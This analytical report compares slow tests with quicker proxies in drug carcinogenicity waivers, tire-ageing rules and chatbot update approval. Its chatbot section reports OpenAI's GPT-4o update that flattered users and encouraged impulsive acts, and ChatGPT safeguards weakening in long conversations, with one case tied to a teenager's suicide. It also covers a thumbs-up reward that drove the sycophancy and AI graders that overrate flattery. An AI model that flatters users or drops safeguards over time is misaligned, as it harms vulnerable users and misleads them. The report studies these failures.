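Unanimous support from the regulators didn't make a waiver much safer either. Of the 12 drugs on which all the regulators supported a waiver, 3 caused tumors, 2 had unclear results and 7 were clean. Of the 12 on which they disagreed, 2 caused tumors, 3 were unclear and 7 were clean. A second or third regulator can catch an omission the first missed, but they all worked from the same document and the same textbook knowledge of what counts as a warning. When that knowledge has a gap, they will probably all make the same mistake.

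ICH has since revised its rules to treat an unexplained change in the weight of reproductive organs as a possible sign of hormonal trouble, so the heart drug would presumably not qualify for a waiver now. But regulators added this after seeing the cancer, so the record should not be rescored as 11 correct out of 11, and the improved rule still needs to be tested on new drugs.

### Why the order matters

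The 2011 analysis covered four times as many drugs as the prospective study, but the smaller study is better evidence for a waiver because its predictions were filed before the results arrived. A researcher who already knows which drugs caused tumors can try many possible warning signs and keep those that fit. Some will fit by luck, and they won't predict tumors as well in the next set of drugs.

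Hindsight also affects how people read each case. Before the uterine cancer was known, several teams of experts looked at the heavy uterus and passed the heart drug. Someone classifying the drug after learning about the cancer would have seen the heavy uterus as obvious evidence of a hormonal effect and entered the drug in the table as a success for the three warning signs.

A method can look much more accurate on past cases than it proves to be in a prospective study. Bourcier and colleagues cite an analysis of 289 drugs with known results, in which pharmacology and tissue changes together identified 98% of the drugs that cause tumors in rats and 92% of those that don't. The prospective study's measures aren't quite the same, but only its predictions of no tumors held up: 11 of the 12 drugs that regulators rated unlikely to cause tumors had clean or unclear results, while only 4 of the 12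 that they rated likely to cause rat tumors clearly did. A back-test of an early-warning test for AI models may overstate its accuracy in the same way if its designers already knew the results.

Predicting in advance also tests the people who will apply the rule. The 2011 analysis measured how often three warning signs went with tumors, but it could not show whether US and Japanese regulators would agree that a particular drug had one. They disagreed on half of the possible waivers, which a company planning a worldwide launch needs to know.

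One weakness of the prospective study was that companies completed 60% of their documents in months 13 to 18 of the rat study, when some animals may already have had visible tumors. The rules barred companies from using interim results, and the regulators later moved the deadline from 18 months to 14, but it would have been better to require every prediction before the first dose.

### Which drugs can skip the study

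ICH published the new rules in August 2022 as an addendum to the old guideline. *Testing for Carcinogenicity of Pharmaceuticals S1B(R1)* (2022) lists six kinds of evidence that a company should weigh together. It sets no points system or pass mark, because the importance of each kind of evidence depends on the drug.

| Evidence | Favors a waiver | Favors running the rat study |
|---|---|---|
| The drug's intended target | Well understood and not linked to cancer | New, or with complicated effects on cell growth |
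| Other things the drug acts on | A broad screen finds nothing worrying | Unexplained or poorly tested effects |
| Tissues from the six-month rat study | No overgrowth or lasting damage, or a good explanation for it | Overgrowth or damage that nobody can explain |
| Hormones | No changes in hormone-related organs, or changes known not to matter in people | Unexplained changes, including in organ weight |
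| Genetic damage | Clearly absent or clearly present | Mixed results |
| Immune system | No effect, or broad suppression | Effects of uncertain importance |

In two of the rows, clear evidence of danger also favors a waiver. If a drug damages DNA or broadly suppresses the immune system, regulators already have reason to warn patients about cancer. A rat study won't change that, and one that finds no tumors might falsely reassure people. In the prospective study, an arthritis drug that suppressed the immune system caused no tumors in rats, although patients taking related drugs had developed them.

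Vahle and colleagues go further and think the rat study is generally pointless when the only concern is an effect on the immune system.

Antiviral drugs are among the strongest candidates for a waiver. Many of them act on a viral protein that has no equivalent in mammals, so the intended effect is unlikely to disturb human cells. ICH describes one that had no effect on tissues in the six-month study at up to 31 times the human exposure, and showed no sign of harming hormones, genes or the immune system. Other drugs with the same target had not caused tumors in two-year rat studies, and the new drug didn't cause any in its own two-year study either.

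Another of ICH's example drugs blocked an enzyme that helps damaged cells die. Blocking it could in theory let tumors grow, and animal experiments had shown it both promoting and suppressing cancer. The company couldn't explain changes in the rats' kidneys and stomachs, and no similar drug had been tested in a long rat study. The regulators rated the risk uncertain, and in the two-year study the rats developed more pituitary tumors and developed them sooner.

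A drug with a new target can still qualify for a waiver, but the company needs extra evidence to make up for the lack of similar drugs. For one asthma drug that qualified, mice bred without its target had stayed healthy for a year, and the six-month rat study showed no overgrowth at about 54 times the human exposure. But in the prospective study, the regulators unanimously supported waivers for only two of the 12 drugs with new targets, compared with 10 of the other 33.

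ICH still recommends a mouse cancer study for most drugs that skip the rat study, preferably the six-month version in mice that carry a human cancer gene. So even if waiving the rat study is a mistake, the mouse study may detect the cancer risk. Any drug whose cancer risk to humans remains uncertain must still go through the two-year rat study.

### Using the waiver since 2022

The US published its version in November 2022 (Federal Register, 2022). Switzerland's regulator began offering companies advice on waivers the following year, according to Walder Wyss' *Swissmedic offers Scientific Advice for Weight-of-Evidence Approach* (2023). The FDA set up a forum of senior reviewers to support the new approach (ACT Signature Webinars, *ICH S1B(R1)*).

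A company can run the study without asking anyone, but if it wants to skip the study, it should consult the regulator in each region where it plans to sell the drug. If the US and Europe agree to a waiver and Japan refuses, the company still has to run the study. The 12 cases in which every regulator was willing to waive the study are therefore a better guide to the savings than the 24 in which at least one was.

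The timing also discourages companies from asking for a waiver. The most important evidence comes from the six-month rat study, which companies often run fairly late in development. If a regulator takes months to reply and then refuses, the company may have to delay its application by years while it completes the two-year study. A cautious company that can't predict the answer might start the two-year study instead of asking. Vahle and colleagues say that a review of three to four months would help.

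As of October 2026, no regulator appears to have published a count of the waivers it has granted or refused, so it's hard to say how much the rules have changed in practice. Lhasa Limited's *Insights From The Experts* summarizes a panel discussion in which experts stressed that each case depends on its own evidence and that agencies' expectations can differ.

Companies have complained about similar vagueness in a separate FDA draft on cancer drugs, which also asks them to weigh several kinds of evidence. RAPS's *Stakeholders call for flexibility in guidance aimed at reducing animal testing* reports that PhRMA, the US drug makers' trade group, objected that the draft lists the evidence but doesn't explain how regulators will weigh it. Much the same objection could be made to the rat-study rules, although ICH's worked examples and the 45 published cases give companies more guidance.

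A bigger problem is that mistaken waivers are hard to detect. Once a drug skips the rat study, nobody finds out whether the rats would have developed tumors, and a small increase in human cancers could take decades to notice. Regulators could keep checking by requiring the study for a random share of the drugs that qualify for a waiver. But each study would use several hundred rats, and the waiver is meant partly to spare animals.

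Agencies can check their waiver decisions more cheaply when they disagree about a drug. If one agency accepts a waiver and another refuses, the company runs the study anyway, so the first agency can find out whether the waiver would have been a mistake. These drugs aren't a random sample and probably include more of the difficult cases. But if agencies published their ratings alongside the rat results, they could add to the record of 45 drugs without using any extra animals.

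## Tire ageing: a slow test that was developed and not required

Regulators had decades of rat studies to review before they began waiving the requirement for them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, spent about ten years developing a slow test for tire ageing, then decided in 2014 not to require it. It did so partly because fewer people seemed to be dying in tire-related crashes.

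A car tire has steel belts under its tread, with rubber between them. Oxygen, mostly from the compressed air inside the tire, seeps into this rubber and reacts with it. Heat speeds up the reaction. Over the years the rubber hardens and sticks less firmly to the steel. Cracks form at the edges of the belts and spread between them as the tire flexes, and eventually the tread can peel off. Nearly all the damage is inside the tire, so a driver is unlikely to notice it. A spare tire also weakens with age, even if it has never been used.

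The federal standard requires tests only on new tires. A laboratory runs each tire against a large rotating drum, called a roadwheel, at high speed or under a heavy load. These tests are the proxy. In the slow test, the laboratory would age the tire before running it on the roadwheel.

### The Firestone failures

In 2000 Firestone recalled tires whose treads were separating on Ford Explorers and other Ford sport utility vehicles. The tires had met the federal standard but lost their treads at high rates after several years of use, according to *Tire Aging*, an article from Safety Research & Strategies, a group that campaigns on the issue. NHTSA (2003) noted that the failures began to appear only after two or three years of use, and that testing new tires "may not identify defective designs".

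The failures were concentrated in hot places. NHTSA's *Research Report to Congress on Tire Aging* (2007) reports that about 90% of the deaths in these Explorer crashes occurred in southern states. A large insurer found a similar pattern in its tire claims from 2002 to 2006. Five hot states had 27% of its customers but 77% of the claims, and 84% of the claims from those states involved tires more than six years old.

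Congress responded in November 2000 with the TREAD Act, which ordered NHTSA to update its tire standards. Some members also suggested a test for ageing. NHTSA proposed three possible ageing tests in 2002, but the industry objected and had no agreed method of its own. In 2003 the agency adopted FMVSS 139, a standard with tougher speed and endurance tests and a new low-pressure test. It put off the ageing test until it had done more research.

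### Used tires from Phoenix

In spring 2003 NHTSA collected 493 used tires in Phoenix, which has the highest daily maximum temperatures of any large city in the continental United States. The agency compared 181 of them, from six models, with new tires of the same models.

In the high-speed test, all the new tires and 95% of the used ones lasted through the stage that matched the federal test. In the endurance test, all the new tires lasted the required 34 hours, but only 59% of the used ones did. So passing when new did not guarantee that a tire would still pass after several years in Phoenix. Ageing probably wasn't the only cause of the failures, because some of the used tires had also covered more than 50,000 miles.

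### Four years in five weeks

To turn this into a test for new tires, NHTSA needed a way to age them quickly. It tried three methods that companies had suggested. Michelin's ran tires on a roadwheel for up to 500 hours, and Continental's for up to 240. Many tires broke before they had aged enough, and only two of the 77 early failures involved even a partial tread separation. Like the burst test for gas pipe, these methods mostly sped up a different failure from the one of interest.

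Ford's method worked better. Engineers filled the tire with half oxygen and half nitrogen (ordinary air is about 21% oxygen) and left it in a hot oven. At 55 to 65 °C, the rubber aged to resemble rubber from the Phoenix tires. At 70 °C it sometimes didn't, so the engineers couldn't shorten the test by raising the temperature that far. They also had to replace the gas every week because oxygen leaked out, which slowed the ageing.

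Eight weeks in an oven at 65 °C aged the tires too much, so NHTSA settled on five. *Tire Aging*, a presentation by an NHTSA engineer, describes the final procedure. The laboratory runs the tire for two hours at 50 mph, ages it in the oven and then puts it through the federal endurance and low-pressure tests. The agency later estimated that the five weeks in the oven reproduce about four years of service in Phoenix. Ford's research suggests that a tire would take roughly twice as long to age that much in the coldest states.

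NHTSA aged tires in an oven about 40 times faster than normal, and adjusted the oven until the results matched tires from the road. That match is much stronger evidence than an Arrhenius calculation, which would be hard to trust on its own for so large a speed-up. But the match was incomplete, because the oven reproduced the chemical changes in the rubber but not the internal cracks that years of flexing had caused in the used tires. Running tires on the wheel for a day before the oven didn't produce those cracks either.

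The targets also came from only six models. When NHTSA refined the method on 18 more, it had no Phoenix tires of those models for comparison, so it aimed for the average change in the first six. Different kinds of tire age at different rates, so five weeks may be too harsh for some and too gentle for others. In some heavy-duty light-truck tires, gas collected between the layers and caused blisters or ruptures in the oven, so a tire might fail because of a flaw in the test.

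Other research supported the method. Ford tested about 2,500 tires from six cities and found that its oven-aged tires correlated well with naturally aged ones. MacIsaac reports in *Summary of NHTSA Tire Aging Test Development Research* that when NHTSA tried its procedure on 20 further models, more tires failed on the wheel after longer ageing, and those that passed had features that made them more resistant to heat. Ford was confident enough to require an ageing test, with eight weeks in the oven, for the tires it fits to new vehicles.

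### The decision in 2014

NHTSA announced its decision not to require the test in a March 2014 summary of its research. Modern Tire Dealer's *A 3-step approach to tire aging findings* reported the agency's three reasons. Tires that met FMVSS 139 held up better after oven ageing than older designs, pressure monitors were alerting drivers to underinflated tires, and crash data showed that tires were performing better on the road.

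The crash figures compared yearly averages before and after 2007, when the new tire standard and the rule requiring monitors both took full effect:

| | 1995–2006 | 2007–2010 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tire-related crashes | 17,019 | 11,047 | −35% |
| Injuries | 11,005 | 6,361 | −42% |
| Deaths | 386 | 195 | −50% |

Even before 2007, ageing accounted for only some of these deaths. NHTSA's engineer used data from 2005 to 2007 and linked 90 deaths to ageing. Most tires wear out before they get very old. *Interim Update* (MacIsaac, 2004) gives an average service life of 3.8 years. A spokesman for the tire makers' association called the decision not to require the test sound because the agency had "had trouble quantifying any benefit" from an ageing standard.

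### What the oven showed about newer tires

The oven results are the best of the three reasons, because NHTSA had put tires built to the new standard through the slow test itself. NTSB's *Selected Issues in Passenger Vehicle Tire Safety* (2015), a review by the agency that investigated the Waterloo pipe explosion, sets out the results:

| Tires after oven ageing and wheel tests | Tested | No visible damage | Less serious damage | Serious damage |
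|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built before FMVSS 139 | 40 | 23 (57.5%) | 3 (7.5%) | 14 (35%) |
| Built to FMVSS 139 | 60 | 33 (55%) | 20 (33.3%) | 7 (11.7%) |

Serious damage, such as a separated tread or sidewall, fell by two-thirds. The drop is probably too large to be due to chance, although the two groups contained different mixes of tires. The newer group had no original-equipment tires, which had held up better than replacements in earlier tests, so the real improvement may be larger.

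But the share of tires with any damage did not fall. All 60 newer tires were built to a standard that included the tougher proxy tests, and 7 of them still came apart badly after simulated ageing. If only serious damage counts as failing the slow test, the residual risk is about 12%, though with only 60 tires it could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 23%. If cracks and bubbles count too, it is 45%. NHTSA did not have to choose between these definitions of failure because it never set a pass mark.

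These percentages are not the chance of a crash, because the wheel tests are severe and many drivers replace their tires before the tires reach the equivalent age. The results show that the new standard made tires more durable, but they don't show that a tire that passes when new will also pass when old.

### Pressure monitors

Underinflated tires run hot, and heat speeds up ageing, so a pressure monitor can plausibly slow ageing. In a 2011 survey, 23% of vehicles without monitors had at least one tire 25% or more below the recommended pressure, compared with 12% of vehicles with them.

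A pressure monitor can't stop oxygen from attacking the rubber in a properly inflated tire, though. NHTSA had told Congress much the same in 2007, calling tire maintenance "totally independent" of oxidation. That was too strong, since low pressure adds heat, but correct pressure doesn't protect a tire from the heat of a Phoenix summer. The NTSB also worried that drivers might stop checking their tires and wait for the warning light, or fail to replace a sensor when its battery ran out.

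### Thirteen deaths in four years

NHTSA had never required the ageing test, so its crash figures don't have the problem seen in the mattress case, where the disputed test may itself have been preventing deaths. The fall in deaths since 2007 is still very weak evidence.

The figures came from a sample of about 4,600 crashes a year, which investigators studied in detail and NHTSA scaled up to the whole country. Very few of the sampled crashes involved both a tire failure and a death. The NTSB compared the sample with a separate database that covers every fatal crash police report:

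| Year | Tire-related deaths in the sample | National estimate from the sample | Deaths in the full count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 6 | 379 | 596 |
| 2008 | 5 | 295 | 492 |
| 2009 | 0 | 0 | 539 |
| 2010 | 2 | 44 | 627 |
| 2011 | 0 | 0 | 587 |
| 2012 | 1 | 5 | 665 |

The estimate for the period after the new rules is therefore based on 13 deaths. When NHTSA reanalyzed the sample for the NTSB, it estimated about 300 deaths a year before 2007 and 200 a year in 2007–2010, but the margins of error ran from 0 to 700 and from 0 to 500. Excluding 2000, when the Firestone tires were failing, lowers the earlier average and shrinks the fall in the reanalyzed figures by nearly half.

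The full count relies on a police officer's opinion that a tire contributed to the crash, which is a weakness, but it is much less affected by chance. By that count, deaths in tire-related passenger-vehicle crashes fell by 9% between 2000–2006 and 2007–2013, while all road deaths fell by 18%. Some of the overall decline came during a recession, when road deaths fell sharply, and newer vehicles may also have helped drivers keep control after a tire failed. Because tire-related deaths fell more slowly than road deaths overall, there is little evidence here that the new tire rules reduced them.

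The claimed fall in deaths, from 386 to 195, was also nearly five times as large as NHTSA had forecast. It had expected the monitors to prevent 37 deaths a year and the new tire standard to prevent one to four, together about 10% of tire-related deaths. The difference should have raised doubts about the data.

### Too early to see old tires

Even perfect crash data from 2007 to 2010 could not have shown how tires built to the new standard would age. A tire made when the standard took effect in 2007 was three years old in 2010, the age at which the Firestone failures began to appear. Most of the insurer's claims in hot states came from tires twice that old. A tire made when the standard took effect was not yet seven when NHTSA announced its decision in March 2014, and it would not turn ten until 2017.

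Most of the older tires on the road in 2007–2010 were therefore built before the new standard took effect, and many cars had no pressure monitor. Any fall in deaths from tire ageing in those years must have come largely from something other than the standard and the monitors.

The NTSB recommended in 2015 that NHTSA work out how much crash risk from ageing remained under the new rules and, if necessary, promote its ageing test. NHTSA (2016) replied that its test and crash data suggested the risk had fallen significantly. In the same letter, it acknowledged that there was still little crash data on tires that met the new standard and were well past their makers' suggested lifespan, usually ten years. It promised to keep monitoring the data, but it had already decided not to require the test.

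### Objections and later counts

NHTSA had been giving a figure of 200 tire-related crash deaths a year, but its website later put the number for 2015 at 719, according to Buffalo's Fire's *Federal Regulators Deflated the Numbers on Tire-Related Crash Deaths*. The Safety Institute (2018), an advocacy group, wrote to the agency that 733 deaths in 2016 did not reflect a 50% fall from 386, and asked it to review the decision.

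That comparison mixes two ways of counting, so it can't show that deaths rose. The full count of deaths in tire-related crashes, which covers all kinds of vehicle, averaged about 735 a year in 2000–2006, almost exactly the 2016 figure. NHTSA counted 738 in 2017.

NHTSA's latest figure is 511 deaths for 2024, about 30% below the 2000–2006 average if it counted deaths the same way in both periods. By 2024, most tires in use, including most old ones, would have met the new standard. The standard may therefore have reduced deaths, but the drop appeared long after NHTSA had claimed it, and monitors and safer vehicles could also explain some of it.

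Sean Kane, who founded The Safety Institute and runs the firm Safety Research & Strategies, didn't think a new test was the main answer. In the firm's *NHTSA to Initiate Consumer Awareness Campaign on Tire Age* (2014), he blamed labels that hide a tire's age in a code and makers who don't adequately tell drivers when to replace old tires. Many car makers recommend replacement after six years, and many tire makers after ten. A readable date would help drivers follow that advice whether or not the tire had passed an ageing test. NHTSA chose a public-awareness campaign, and as of October 2026 the federal standard still appears to have no ageing test.

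Crash records still don't show how well newer tires age, because most don't include the date a tire was made. Manufacturers must report deaths and injuries linked to their tires, but only for tires less than five years old. In a special survey from 2005 to 2007, investigators recorded the codes that give a tire's age, and NHTSA estimated that ageing played a part in about 23% of tire-related crashes. A repeat of that survey now could include tires built to the new standard that are up to 19 years old.

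## Chatbot updates approved on offline scores and short user trials

NHTSA spent about ten years developing a slow test for tires, but a chatbot may change every few months. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, in just under a year. By the time a six-month study of one version ended, another version would probably have replaced it.

The slow test for a chatbot would follow users for months to see whether a new version left them worse off. OpenAI relied heavily on two quicker proxies. Offline evaluations score a model's answers to prepared questions without involving users. A short live trial, or A/B test, gives the new version to a small group of users and compares them with users of the old one.

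### The update that flattered users

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, fueled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

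OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before launch. The offline evaluations covered math, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. The safety evaluations mostly tested for direct harm by malicious users. In the live trial, OpenAI tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the model, and users seemed to like the new version.

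OpenAI also had experts chat with each new model before launch. Some thought this one felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). OpenAI's guidelines discouraged sycophancy and its staff had discussed the risk, but no evaluation before launch measured it. Some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but that work wasn't yet part of the launch process.

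The update had good numbers, but the company's testers were uneasy about it. The company launched it because the users in the trial had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI initially explained that it had combined several changes that each looked beneficial separately. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so this reward probably pushed the model toward flattery and weakened the influence of the main reward, which had been limiting it. The live trial also counted thumbs-ups. A model trained to get thumbs-ups will tend to do well on that measure, so the trial was a poor check on this change.

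The flattery became obvious within three days, so it was barely a delayed failure. A short test for sycophancy might have caught it, even if a longer trial that measured the same things as before might not have. OpenAI said it would add such tests. It also promised to let some volunteers try models earlier, and to block a launch over behavior problems even if the only evidence was its testers' judgment. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

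The blogger Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting its automated evaluations and live trial over its expert testers. That seems right for this launch, but one case doesn't show how much weight testers should get in general. To judge that, we would need to know how often testers thought a model felt off when it turned out to be fine.

### Safeguards in long conversations

Other chatbot failures take time to appear. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones. For example, the model might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many more messages give an answer that breaks its safety rules. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines* reported that an OpenAI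 spokesperson repeated this after the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine said ChatGPT had assisted in his suicide.

A test that sends one message and grades the reply can't detect this problem. The test has to include long conversations.

OpenAI did not say how much weaker the safeguards became. According to The Decoder, it later claimed that an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations, and that the share of acceptable answers on emotional dependency had risen from 50% to 97%. These are the company's own figures, and they are still proxies because they measure what the model writes, not what happens to the person reading it. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced further work on recognizing risks that emerge over time, so the company evidently thought there was more to fix.

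### Four weeks with a friendlier chatbot

A few researchers have followed users for weeks. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of a chatbot, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. They made the versions by adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity at different strengths. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

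After the first conversation, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap was only 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed between the versions throughout. A one-day trial would have picked the version that people still found more engaging a month later, but greatly exaggerated its lead.

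Attachment, by contrast, increased. Each week, Kirk and colleagues asked people how sad they felt when their conversations ended. Over the month, the warmer versions raised their sadness by 6 points on average. Sadness also rose over time in every group, and faster with the warmer versions. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access, so it may partly reflect the end of the study.

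People who had used the warmer versions were also more interested in having an AI companion in future, by about 6 points. In a separate trial, 1,506 people each had only one conversation. A month later, the warmer versions had made no clear difference to that interest, so a one-conversation test would have missed the effect.

Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of participants became more attached to the chatbot while liking it less. For every 23 people who used a warmer version instead of a colder one, about one more person developed this pattern. The pattern is based on questionnaire answers and is not a diagnosis, and the statistical evidence for the difference between versions is fairly weak.

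The warmer versions had no measurable effect on loneliness, depression or general wellbeing over the four weeks. That is somewhat reassuring, though a month is short compared with how long people use these products.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes another four-week trial, with 981 people. The assigned type of chatbot or conversation made no significant difference, but people who chose to use the chatbot more did worse. This may be because people who were already struggling used it more. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, a five-week study of 149 people, those encouraged to use AI for emotional support reported growing more attached to it.

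These studies compare only a few versions of a chatbot. A company that wants to approve updates on offline scores needs to know whether better scores have usually meant better results for users.

### Four kinds of evidence for an offline score

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) examines when a company can skip the live trial and launch a change based on the change's offline score. Schultzberg works at Spotify, and his main example is a customer-support chatbot. The offline score is the share of sampled replies that correctly resolve the customer's problem, as graded by another AI model. The live trial measures how many customers have their problem solved without needing a human or coming back within seven days.

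In this setting, the live trial is the slow test and the offline score is the proxy. Schultzberg distinguishes four things that people might mean when they call the score valid:

| Kind of validity | What it would mean for the support chatbot |
|---|---|
| Output-level | The AI grader and a human agree on which replies are good |
| Cross-system | Models that score higher are also the ones people prefer |
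| Unit-level | Within one trial, a change affects each customer's result only through that customer's score |
| Trial-level | Changes that raise the score more also solve more customers' problems |

Companies usually check the first two. Unit-level validity is Prentice's criterion from drug trials, and it doesn't fit offline scores well, because the score comes from prepared questions and the outcome comes from real customers. The launch decision depends on trial-level validity. Establishing that requires the same kind of evidence the FDA looked for across myeloma trials, with each past change to the chatbot counting as one trial.

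Schultzberg proves that a score can have unit-level validity without trial-level validity, and vice versa. Suppose every change raises the score, and each one affects customers only through what the score measures. In half the changes, a higher score goes with happier customers, and in the other half with less happy customers. Each change meets Prentice's criterion, but the company can't predict from a higher score whether the next change will benefit customers.

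### How noise hides a useful score

In a company's record of past changes, both the offline and live results are noisy, because offline tests use a limited number of questions and live trials include a limited number of users. This noise makes the link between offline and live results across trials look weaker than it is.

In Schultzberg's invented example, the true offline effects of past changes have a variance of 4, and measurement noise adds 1. The true effects on customers have a variance of 0.09, and noise adds another 0.09. (Effects are in percentage points.) If the true R² is 0.6, the company will observe:

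0.6 × 4/(4 + 1) × 0.09/(0.09 + 0.09) = 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24

A company that saw an R² of 0.24 might discard a score that was quite informative. But it usually knows roughly how noisy each measurement was, so it can subtract the noise variance from the variance of each effect and recover the 0.6. The covariance between the two effects needs no correction if their errors are unrelated.

This last condition matters because, if the company computes both results from the same conversations, a lucky sample can make both look better. In one simulation where the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the corrected R² was 0.98 when the true value was 0.6.

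Even when the correction works on average, a single corrected estimate can be far from the true value. With 200 past changes, a true R² of 0.5 and as much noise as real variation, the typical error was about 0.17.

### The ship/test/kill rule

Once the company knows how the two effects relate, it can estimate the chance that a new change would fail to help users. Under Schultzberg's rule, the company launches ("ships") the change if this chance is below a limit the company chooses. It rejects ("kills") the change if the chance that it would help is below the same limit. Otherwise, it runs a live trial.

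In the example, the average change improves the offline score by 0.5 points and the share of problems solved by 0.05 points. True effects on customers vary widely around that average, so about 43% of changes don't help at all. If a new change has a measured offline gain of *x*, and the effects follow a normal distribution, the best prediction of its effect on customers is:

predicted effect = 0.05 + 0.093 × (*x* − 0.5)

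The true effect varies around this prediction with a standard deviation of about 0.216. For the chance of no benefit to be 5%, the prediction must be 1.645 standard deviations above zero, or about 0.356 points. Solving for *x* gives an offline gain of 3.79 points.

Most teams would consider a 2-point gain a clear success, but the change would still have about a 19% chance of not helping customers. Under the rule, the team would test it in a live trial.

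The required gain depends heavily on how well the score predicts the outcome. Schultzberg gives these results for a 5% limit:

| True R² | Offline gain needed to ship | Shipped | Killed | Sent to a live trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6.28 points | 0.5% | 0.1% | 99.4% |
| 0.6 | 3.79 points | 7.1% | 2.5% | 90.4% |
| 0.9 | 2.35 points | 20.3% | 11.1% | 68.6% |

With an R² of 0.6, the company avoids only about one live trial in ten. Even with an excellent R² of 0.9, more than two-thirds of changes still need a trial. Halving the offline test's measurement error helps a little. If the company accepts a 10% risk, it lowers the required gain from 2.94 to 2.36 points.

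These figures apply to a company that knows the true relationship, but in practice a company has to estimate it. Simulated companies that aimed for at most 5% wrong launches averaged 3.3% when they had 100 past changes to learn from, but one in five of them exceeded 5%. With 400 past changes, one in seventeen still did.

The rule also counts a launch as correct whenever its average effect on users is positive, even if the change slightly helps most people and badly harms a few. That may be acceptable for a support chatbot, but emotional reliance and suicide risk are concerns because of the harm to a small number of people.

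### When past changes are a poor guide

The calculation works only if the relationship between score and outcome was the same across past changes and stays the same for the next one. Schultzberg calls this the strongest assumption in the paper.

The GPT-4o update shows how approving updates this way can fail. OpenAI combined a new training reward with several other changes. The new reward made flattery more likely, and the offline evaluations didn't measure flattery, so even a long record of earlier updates might have been little help in predicting the effects of this one.

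Companies will also be tempted to combine different kinds of changes to get a bigger record. In one simulation, the R² was 0.72 for changes like small edits to a chatbot's instructions and 0.02 for changes like replacing the whole model. Combining them gave 0.27, which was too low for the first group and too high for the second. When Schultzberg applied the combined rule to the second group with a 5% limit, 10.6% of the launches were wrong. A rule based on that group alone would have sent every change to a live trial.

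Combining groups can even produce a correlation that doesn't exist within any of them. Suppose model replacements tend to have large effects on both the score and users, and small edits tend to have small effects on both. The score might not predict the effect on users within either group, yet the combined R² in Schultzberg's example is 0.81. He therefore wants companies to define their groups before looking at the results.

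This doesn't help if nobody knows the groups exist. Schultzberg also simulated a record in which, without the company knowing, one change in five followed a different, weaker relationship. The estimated R² was close to the true value, but 26% of launches were wrong when the company had aimed for 10%.

Another problem is that many companies ran live trials only on changes that had already done well offline. This can make the offline score look more useful than it is, even though we might expect the narrower range of results to make it look less useful. The noise correction can subtract more variation than the company's record contains, and in one of Schultzberg's examples it turns a true R² of 0.6 into 1. A company can correct the error if it knows exactly which changes it screened out and why, but informal screening may leave no record of those decisions.

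### A grader that treats two versions differently

Offline scores often come from an AI model that grades another model's replies. The grader's mistakes matter little if it makes them at the same rates for the old and new versions. In Schultzberg's example, a grader that passes 90% of good replies and 5% of bad ones turns a true improvement of 2 points into a measured 1.7. If the measured effect of every change shrinks by the same proportion, the company can still compare the changes.

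Suppose the grader is slightly worse at recognizing good replies from the new version, perhaps because it isn't used to their style. It passes 87% of them instead of 90%:

| Out of 10,000 replies | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Good replies | 6,300 | 6,500 |
| Good replies that pass | 5,670 | 5,655 |
| Bad replies that pass | 185 | 175 |
| All replies that pass | 5,855 | 5,830 |

The new version gives 200 more good replies, but its score falls by a quarter of a point. Testing more replies would only make the company more confident in the wrong answer.

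If the company knows only that the grader's accuracy might differ by up to 3 points between versions, a measured loss of 0.25 points could mean anything from a true loss of 3.8 points to a true gain of 3.2. To narrow that range, people have to grade a sample of replies from both versions so that the company can measure the grader's accuracy on each.

A grader can also overrate a new version, for example if it mistakes flattery for helpfulness and the new version flatters more. AI graders sometimes favor their own writing, which could unfairly raise the score of a new version built on the same model as the grader.

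### Headlines at Upworthy

Schultzberg tried the rule on data from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article on randomly chosen readers. He excluded tests with a known fault in the randomization and those with too few readers, which left 183 headline changes. For the offline score, an AI model rated from 0 to 100 how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. The live outcome was how often readers clicked.

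Both measurements were fairly precise, but the corrected R² was only 0.023. With a 10% limit on wrong launches, a new headline would need to score 134 points higher than the old one on a scale that goes up to 100. Under the rule, all 183 changes therefore needed a live trial.

Schultzberg knew that the score and the outcome measured different things, so this test isn't good evidence that offline scores are useless. A clear headline may even get fewer clicks than one that makes people curious. The test does show that the rule falls back on live trials when a score is uninformative. But because the test launched nothing, it gives no real example of the rule correctly skipping a trial.

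### Keeping an audit sample

Once a company with a good record starts using the rule, it runs live trials only on changes with middling scores. With a 10% limit in the support example, these are the changes that score between about −3.0 and +2.9 points. The company launches anything with a higher score without a live trial, so it never finds out whether those changes helped.

The score may then stop predicting the outcome without anyone noticing. Developers might learn to make changes that tend to get the highest scores from the grader without solving customers' problems. Schultzberg shows that the remaining trials are consistent with any rate of wrong launches among the high-scoring changes, from zero to 100%, unless the company assumes that the score still predicts the outcome for those changes as it did before.

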